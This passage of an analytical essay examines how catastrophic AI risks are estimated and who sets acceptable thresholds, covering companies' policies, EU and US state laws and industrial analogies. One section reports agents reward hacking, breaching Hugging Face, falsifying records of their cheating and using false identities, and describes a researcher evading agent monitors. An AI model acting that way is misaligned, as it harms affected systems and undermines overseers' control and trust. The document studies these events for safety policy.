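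Ord and colleagues show how to allow for such flaws. When experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, they really calculate it on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster must happen either with A true or with A false, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. This gives:

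P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as one in a billion (10⁻⁹), but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The probability that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under 10⁻⁹, while the probability that the argument is wrong and disaster happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, or 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

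One in 1,000 is a moderate estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The collider analysis had around 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

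The second term is hard to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The collider would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 0.15%. They admit that we have very little idea what that chance really is. Since a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, as the earlier collider's did, someone could reasonably put the chance far below 0.15%.

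Calculating a smaller probability doesn't help if the calculation itself may be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the collider's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw in the calculation were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the corrected risk would be 10⁻¹². That is tiny, but it is at least 10²⁸ times the original figure, so the original figure hardly affects the total risk.

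A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. The Geneva collider's defenders argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. Even if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if such black holes were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the Earth to be in danger.

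The correction applies to confident claims about AI in either direction. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1% if it is, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. Suppose instead that someone argues catastrophe is 99% certain. If there is a 50% chance that this argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it is, the overall risk falls to 52%. These numbers are invented, but they show why extreme estimates are hard to justify when there is much doubt about the reasoning behind them.

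The physicists could also reassure people in a way that AI developers can't. They had tested theories of the relevant forces, and cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. AI developers have no comparable natural record for advanced AI.

### The American rule of 1986

American environmental law once had a rule for disasters that are unlikely and hard to test. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and from 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required them to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information. In 1983, a federal appeals court applied the rule to a proposed oil port in Texas and told the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

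Critics objected that opponents of a project could always imagine something worse. In 1986, the Council replaced the requirement with a rule that agencies consider catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis was "supported by credible scientific evidence", "not based on pure conjecture", and "within the rule of reason". The last condition roughly meant that agencies did not have to go to absurd lengths.

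This is a sensible way to treat a scenario that no test can refute. It requires evidence behind the analysis, but not a probability or proof that the disaster could happen. The scenario of a novice with a biological weapon would pass easily, because researchers have measured what models know and where novices fail. A scenario in which a future superintelligence kills everyone would be harder to judge. Barnett and colleagues would call it conjecture, and its defenders would point to experiments on its separate steps. Under the rule, they would argue about whether that evidence is good enough, which is a better question than whether the whole scenario is falsifiable.

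The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989, and a major rewrite of the regulations in 2020 kept the wording. But in November 2024, an appeals court panel concluded that the Council had never had the power to issue binding rules. President Trump then withdrew the order the Council had relied on, and in April 2025 the Council removed all of its regulations. The underlying law still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but doesn't specify whether these include unlikely catastrophes.

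### Pascal's mugging

A rule that admits unlikely catastrophes needs some way to exclude ridiculous ones. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a billion billion people. You think there is at most a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. At those odds, refusing would still mean a million expected deaths, so it seems that you should pay. If you lower your estimate, he can always threaten more people.

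The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is a good reason to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in claims that extinction matters more than everything else because it would prevent all future people from existing. With stakes that large, almost any nonzero probability can justify almost any policy.

One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested roughly one in two quadrillion. These thresholds differ by a factor of hundreds of billions, and it is hard to see how to choose between them. Like engineers' screening cut-offs, such a threshold can also exclude many small risks that add up to a large one.

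It seems better to ask for a mechanism by which the catastrophe could happen. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous and the two possibilities cancel out. Similarly, you have no more reason to think that the mugger will punish you for refusing than that some other magician will punish you for paying.

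Serious AI scenarios do have mechanisms, and people who defend them rarely rely on tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament gave an estimate of 0.38%, far above one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures may be vast overestimates, and they could be right, but a comparison with Pascal doesn't help to settle whether the estimates are sound. The comparison is fair when someone has no evidence for a probability and relies entirely on the size of the harm.

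### Making a scenario answerable

OpenAI excludes a risk from its most closely watched categories if the risk isn't "measurable". A less drastic response is to ask the people who propose a scenario to make it easier to check.

A scenario's proposers can start by naming precursors, the milder events they would expect to see first. A precursor is useful only if it is much more likely when the scenario is true than when it is false. "Models will make mistakes" fails this test because everyone expects mistakes. "Models in real use will secretly weaken the training of their successors, though this doesn't help with any task they have been given" is much better, because few people who think AI is safe would predict it. The proposers should also say what they will conclude if the precursor doesn't appear.

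The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a warning scheme of this kind in February 2026. The scheme lists behaviours that could point to a loss of control, including deception, manipulation, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. It grades events from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control have fundamentally failed.

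Researchers can also measure how often their tests work by planting a flaw. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, though the fourth had less access to the model. If tests caught three-quarters of misaligned models, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of misalignment to about 2.7%. But four teams are far too few to establish that rate, and a flaw that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one.

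A person can also stand in for the flawed model. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get around the monitors on its AI agents, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But monitors can usually read a model's written reasoning, and if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in words that people can read.

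Finally, someone should set a date for reviewing the evidence and say who must act on it. Axios noted in August 2026 that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated back to 2023, although models were by then reaching its highest thresholds. A date alone would not have been enough. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not understand how significant this was.

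OpenAI has since made rules about who must respond to such signs. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the cannot-rule-out standard on a small scale and with a short deadline.

### What the 2026 incidents bear out

Both sides had an unusual chance to compare their predictions with events after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July and Claude models carried out four break-ins during tests.

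The incidents confirm that models have the abilities many scenarios assume. This should not have been a surprise. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites several independent tests that had already suggested leading models could carry out such an attack, although nobody could have predicted the details.

They also confirm that a model may cross boundaries without anyone asking it to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence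 was unambiguous.

Theorists have long predicted that AI systems with almost any goal would seek access and resources as a means to it. Some of OpenAI's agents did this on a small scale when they stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather things that might be useful to the group. Agents that were supposed to work separately also divided the labour and adopted goals from one another. Anthropic found no coordination in its four cases, all of which involved models working alone.

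The incidents are strong evidence that clean test results can mislead. Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. Its staff had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Nobody knew that d, in the earlier calculation, was low for this kind of behaviour.

The evidence did not support other parts of the scenarios. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. In June, before the incidents came to light, METR had reported that it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify records of their cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive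 humans. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data. People regained control in every case.

The incidents also don't show how models behave in ordinary use, because the companies had turned off or left out many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

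These incidents don't refute the scenario of a patient, deceptive model. The agents acted at once and took large risks for a better score, which is good evidence of recklessness. A model waiting for its chance would probably have stayed quiet, so we would expect to find no sign of one in the records whether or not it exists. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence for or against long-term plotting.

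Deception has occurred on a smaller scale. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent used false identities to pressure a person to accept malicious code. The person refused. IST placed this case and the others at Level 2 of its scheme. Level 2 requires several consistent warning signs and behaviour that has spread from testing into real use.

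That grading shows why it helps to write down the levels first, but also how much still depends on judgment. Every incident began in a test, and IST counts them as real use because the agents reached real systems. It also lists "scheming" among the behaviours, although it says the agents seemed focused on their tasks and not on any broader goal. A sceptic could fairly place the incidents one level lower.

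Commentators drew different lessons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways, as some theories of misalignment predict. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson is that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. The two readings are compatible, since a company can exaggerate an event that did match a prediction.

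Barnett and colleagues were also partly right. Eight months earlier, they had written that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and they gave reward hacking as an example. The evidence so far is less favourable to their confidence in gradual correction, because years of patching had not prevented a much more serious form of reward hacking. Still, there are signs of correction. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took the harmful action only after saying that the situation was simulated, which it was.

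Both sides could now commit to predictions about the next two years. If patching works, the rate of such behaviour should keep falling in tests the models have not seen, even as the models become more capable. If patching mainly teaches models to hide the behaviour, the rate should fall in familiar tests while investigators keep finding serious cases elsewhere.

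## Who sets the threshold, and who can challenge it?

Suppose some biology tests of a new model suggest that it could help a novice make a weapon, and others suggest that it couldn't. At AI companies, the chief executive usually decides whether the model has reached the threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to release it.

### Inside the companies

At OpenAI, staff would put the test results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that has already approved the threat model describing the novice. According to OpenAI, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for more research. If the model has reached it, staff write another report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to go ahead. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

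The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The CEO can also decide without the advisory group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. A board committee can reverse the final decision. Outside experts take part only if OpenAI or the advisory group asks them to.

Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who applies the threshold can also move it.

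At Anthropic, specialists would assess the model and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues would look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They must promptly share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint directors to the board. Neither body normally has to approve the report first.

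The Trust has been able to request an outside review since Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, and it also approves the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, so their criticism could appear after the company has acted.

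Anthropic must arrange a review without such a request only if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. Unclear biology results would not trigger this rule. Reviewers also can't block a release. METR, for example, has found Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, but could only report that finding.

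Both companies pay for their safeguards and lose some sales, while legitimate users lose some useful answers. People who never use their models bear much of the remaining risk, and nobody in either process has the job of representing them.

### When a rival is less careful

The decision about the novice may also depend on what other companies do. If a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak filters, the novice can use that one instead. OpenAI therefore allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

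The condition about overall risk is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the rival's filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocks 99%. If the filters fail independently, someone who sends the same request to both models has a 10.9% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). If OpenAI lowers its figure to 95%, that chance rises by a third, to 14.5%, even though OpenAI is still more careful than its rival. OpenAI could argue that the increase is negligible only if most attackers would find the model with the weaker filter anyway, or if the two filters tend to miss the same requests.

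Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, in each case until it meets a safety standard. The first, discussed earlier, is when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' safety. The second promise doesn't apply if even one of them is careless. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

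This reverses the burden of proof. Under its old cannot-rule-out standard, Anthropic had to act if it was unsure about its own model. Now it is released from a promise to delay if it is unsure about its rivals, and a company rarely has strong evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says the earlier policy was never as binding as it seemed. Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

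Both companies' clauses rest on a sound argument that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its customers. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and the least careful one then sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic has a partial check on this. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the risk that other developers already impose, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also say publicly when it thinks the absolute risk is high.

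### The European Union's code

The EU's code of practice gives a government body a role but lets the developer set the threshold. Biological weapons are on the code's mandatory list, so for the model with unclear biology results, nobody would have to argue that the scenario is plausible. The developer would describe how the harm could happen, including, for instance, what the novice already knows and which steps the model would help with. It would then estimate the harm's probability and severity, and compare that estimate with risk tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

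The developer writes the tiers. They must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and one must be higher than any the model has reached. The code doesn't specify how much risk each tier may represent.

OpenAI has three tiers for weapons. The middle tier covers models that give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and its wording is almost the same as that of the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The top tier repeats the framework's Critical threshold. So in this area, following the code means OpenAI checks its models against a standard it had already chosen.

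The code does require OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that the reasoning no longer holds, it must reassess the risk. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees this work for the EU.

Developers send their frameworks and their reports on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model. If the Office disagrees with a developer's tier or estimate, it can ask for documents, use the Commission's powers to interview staff, and test the model itself or hire independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up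 to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission faces a higher burden than the developer. Developers are supposed to leave a margin for what their tests may have missed, but the Commission can demand extra safeguards only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". An unclear test result could therefore give the developer good reason to act without being enough for the Commission to require action.

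### California and New York

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets its own plausibility standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The summary of this threshold in OpenAI's legal framework mentions deaths but not serious injuries.

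"Foreseeable" suggests that a sensible person could see the harm coming, and "material" that the risk is large enough to matter. The law attaches no probability to either word. Alone, the two words would cover a great many scenarios, but the definition also limits how the harm can arise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

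The novice scenario clearly qualifies. An election swung by AI propaganda and a decade of growing dependence on AI do not, because neither is a single incident of a listed kind. A cyberattack that a person directs closely also seems to fall outside the list, however much the model helps.

The California bill doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risks to any particular level. According to another analysis for the state Legislature, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. Developers must explain whether and how they manage these risks, publish that explanation and follow it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

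Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, and the text on the New York State Senate website has the same "foreseeable and material" wording.

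New York also lets developers set the threshold. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires large developers to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, New York's creates an office that can make rules, within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office and the state's Attorney General will share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

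A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Committing to stop at a precise test score creates a legal risk that a vague policy avoids. One way to prevent this is to set minimum standards. A bill before the New York State Senate, in committee as of May 2026, would require the new office to write such standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". If it passes, the office will have to decide what level is unreasonable, which neither state has done so far.

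### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should verify that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of it.

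The accord is a set of voluntary standards that came amid growing calls for tighter rules, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to each hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

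None of the reported terms sets a common level of risk, so two companies could both pass an audit because their filters work as intended, even if one aimed for much less protection. The accord should still help with a problem like Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where the controls did not work as the company believed. It would help less when the controls work but the company has chosen to accept too much risk.

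The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

The administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, which it had not made public when a coalition wrote to it in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own rules. Even government reviewers who are independent of the companies can be hard to challenge if outsiders don't know what standard they apply.

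### Fields where the operator doesn't choose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, rather than the power company, sets the cut-off for the risk of an aircraft crashing into a nuclear plant. The company must meet the published figure before it can run the plant, and people who live nearby can ask for a hearing on the licence. The Federal Aviation Administration likewise tells aircraft makers how rare a catastrophic failure must be. In climate science, a committee chooses the scenarios after open review, but it can't require anyone to act on them.

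| Decision | Who proposes the scenario | Who judges it | Who can overrule | Who pays if the decision is strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release at OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | The CEO or a designee | A board committee | OpenAI and its users |
| Release at Anthropic | Staff | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; it and the Trust must both approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risk | Anthropic and its users |
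| Release under the EU code | The developer, plus four mandatory risks | The developer | The Commission, usually after release | The developer and European users |
| Reactor licence | The regulator and the applicant | The regulator | The courts | The owner and its electricity customers |
| Airliner certificate | The manufacturer, under the regulator's rules | The regulator | The courts | The manufacturer, airlines and passengers |
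| Climate scenario | The scientific committee | The committee, after open review | Nobody, but modelling centres can decline to run it | Modelling centres, in computing time |

Regulators in the older industries still depend on companies' knowledge. Boeing employees did much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator did not fully understand the software that caused the crashes. An official threshold is of little use if the company supplies all the evidence that it has met the threshold and nobody else can check that evidence.

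### How much risk would be acceptable?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed numerical limits on the risk from AI, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths. They recommended using these limits to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then relying mainly on those capability thresholds. They considered risk estimates too unreliable for companies to decide on each release by comparing an estimate with the limit. Their approach would give capability thresholds a stated reason, which most now lack.

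One way to find a number is to extend a limit from another industry. Britain treats more than a one in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people at an industrial site as intolerable. For larger accidents, analysts often lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites are stricter and lower it with the square of the deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare. Starting from the British figure, the two rules give:

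| Deaths | Limit if it falls in proportion to deaths | Limit if it falls with the square of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20 billion a year |

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is 120,000 times the more lenient limit. With safeguards, they thought AI would add about 0.1 points, which is still 10,000 times the limit. The comparison is rough because the British limit covers a single site and the experts' estimates cover the whole world, but adjusting for the number of AI developers would not close the gap.

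Economists can reach a very different answer by counting the benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford considered an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the growth is worth more than the risk:

g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should stop once v reaches 10. Jones starts v at 6, and v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

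How fast v rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Under a common assumption (logarithmic utility), v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of how many times richer people have become. It reaches 10 when they are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. By then they would have accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, v reaches 10 after only four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%.

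Neither figure can serve as a recommendation, because the calculation ignores future generations and assumes an extraordinary rate of growth. But it shows that changing one assumption about what people value can raise the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%. Knowing more about AI models would not settle which assumption is right, so developers have no special authority on that question.

Researchers can instead ask the public which risks it would accept. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had 76 people in Oregon rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles and nuclear power. They also asked how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. Participants generally thought the existing risks were too high, but they would accept more risk from things they considered more beneficial. They also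 applied different standards to voluntary and involuntary risks. An epidemic that began with someone else's chatbot would be an involuntary risk. The participants were members of a civic organisation and their spouses, so they didn't represent the whole public.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. 64% thought such AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The result suggests that most people want a stricter standard than the companies apply. But engineers can't prove that even an aircraft is completely safe, and the institute did not ask how small the remaining risk must be to count as proof, so the survey doesn't provide a threshold.

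### Should developers decide?

Developers know their own models best. They can test a model during training and act on weak evidence within days, as OpenAI did with Astra. New York's proposed minimum standards, by contrast, would take until 2028 to write. A regulator that fixed a test score in law could easily end up enforcing a test that every new model passes.

Outsiders have biases too. People blame regulators for attacks they fail to prevent, but rarely for medicines delayed because a filter slowed the research, which could make regulators too cautious. Governments that see AI as a race with another country might not be cautious enough.

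The case against leaving the decision to developers is that most of the harm could fall on other people. Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. On average, it would save society $1 billion a year. A company worth $200 billion can't lose more than $200 billion, so the same safeguard is worth at most $200 million a year to its shareholders. If it costs $500 million a year, shareholders would be better off without it even though society would benefit from it. This is true even if everyone is honest and agrees on the probability. Executives may well care about more than shareholders' money, but people outside the company can't rely on that.

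Pressure to find that a model lacks dangerous capabilities may also impair the developer's judgment. Karnofsky describes this pressure from inside Anthropic, one of the companies that take these risks most seriously.

Experts broadly support outside checks. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups about 50 proposed safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that leading developers should have third parties audit their models. It is harder to agree on who can act on an audit's findings.

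Anthropic goes further in its own policy, saying it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong, and such rules would remove the company's best excuse for accepting more risk.

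The strongest points on each side concern different parts of the decision. Developers' knowledge and speed matter most in judging what a model can do and which safeguards would stop an attacker, and much less in deciding how many deaths, at what probability, are acceptable for the sake of a useful product. A government could set that limit, let developers propose the capability thresholds and tests that follow from it, and give an independent body enough access to reject them. Developers could still tighten their safeguards immediately, but they would need someone else's agreement to loosen them.

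Such a system would be hard to run. The independent body would need staff who understand the newest models, and AI companies can pay those people far more than a government can. A limit would also bind only the developers under the regulator's jurisdiction. The EU can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop someone elsewhere from using that model to make a virus that spreads to Europe.

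## What does each standard cost when it is wrong?

Whoever sets a threshold will sometimes make it too loose or too strict, and either mistake can have serious consequences. A short calculation shows how likely a disaster must be before a particular safeguard is worth its price.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. Its expected loss is p × L, so a safeguard that removes a share r of the risk saves p × r × L on average. If the safeguard costs C over the same period, it pays for itself when p × r × L is greater than C, which means:

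p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If safeguards cost $200 million a year and halve the risk of a $100 billion disaster, they are worth the money when the disaster's yearly probability is above 0.4%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree about the safeguard. Someone who gives the trillion-dollar disaster a 0.1% chance each year and someone who gives it 5% should both want to pay for the safeguard. Their disagreement affects the decision only if one of them puts the chance below 0.04%.

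US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of at least $1 trillion. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic. If ten developers each had to spend $200 million a year on safeguards to halve that added risk, the spending would break even if AI added 0.4 percentage points, a third of the experts' figure. But a sceptic who thinks the experts' guess is ten times too high would conclude that the safeguards cost too much.

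The formula leaves out irreversibility. It treats a $1 trillion loss once in 1,000 years the same as a $1 billion loss every year, though a country can absorb the annual losses and might never recover from the trillion-dollar one. A company can remove a filter if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to install one even slightly below the break-even point. Restrictions can also do permanent harm, because if they delay a cure by a year, people it could have saved will die.

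The formula also doesn't account for who gets hurt. Under it, a $200 million safeguard that would prevent only $150 million of expected harm isn't worth adopting, even if all the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the product and will get no compensation.

Finally, suppose each of two safeguards costs $200 million and would halve the risk of the trillion-dollar disaster on its own. Once the first is in place, the second removes only a quarter of the original risk, so its break-even probability doubles to 0.08%. Even a safeguard that passes the break-even test may be a poor choice if the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

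### The tsunami that TEPCO set aside

The main buildings of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood about 10 metres above the Pacific. In 1966, its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), planned for a water level of 3.1 metres, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis, which gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* lists raising pumps and making buildings watertight among the company's responses.

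That July, the government's earthquake research headquarters published an assessment that an earthquake like the one that caused a huge tsunami farther north in 1896 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. Its experts gave a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere along the trench a 20% chance within 30 years, according to Japan's Association for the Study of Failure (失敗学会). They put the chance for any one stretch at about 6% over the same period, or roughly 0.2% a year. They later rated their confidence in both the location and the probability as fairly low.

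In March 2008, TEPCO calculated that the water would reach 15.7 metres if the source of the 1896 tsunami lay off Fukushima. Sakae Muto, deputy head of the company's nuclear division, received the result in June and decided to ask the civil engineers to review their method before TEPCO built anything.

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of up to about 15 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The wave flooded the emergency power supplies, and three reactors melted down. Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026) reports that about 470,000 people in Fukushima and nearby areas had to leave their homes, and more than 20,000 still have not returned.

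In 2008, the evidence for the 15.7 metres was too weak to call it a forecast that TEPCO ignored, though it looks like one in hindsight. TEPCO later described the figure, in a statement that Nuclear Engineering International quotes, as a trial analysis "assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". Nobody had predicted a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which releases about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2. The estimate was close to the actual height partly by coincidence.

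But TEPCO knew from an earlier study that water one metre above ground level would enter the buildings and disable the power equipment. TEPCO points out that the study assumed this flood without considering how likely such a tsunami was. By 2008, however, the company also had the government's estimate that the earthquake had a 0.2% chance of happening each year. That is 20,000 times the American cut-off for hazards near nuclear plants, although not every such earthquake would have flooded the site.

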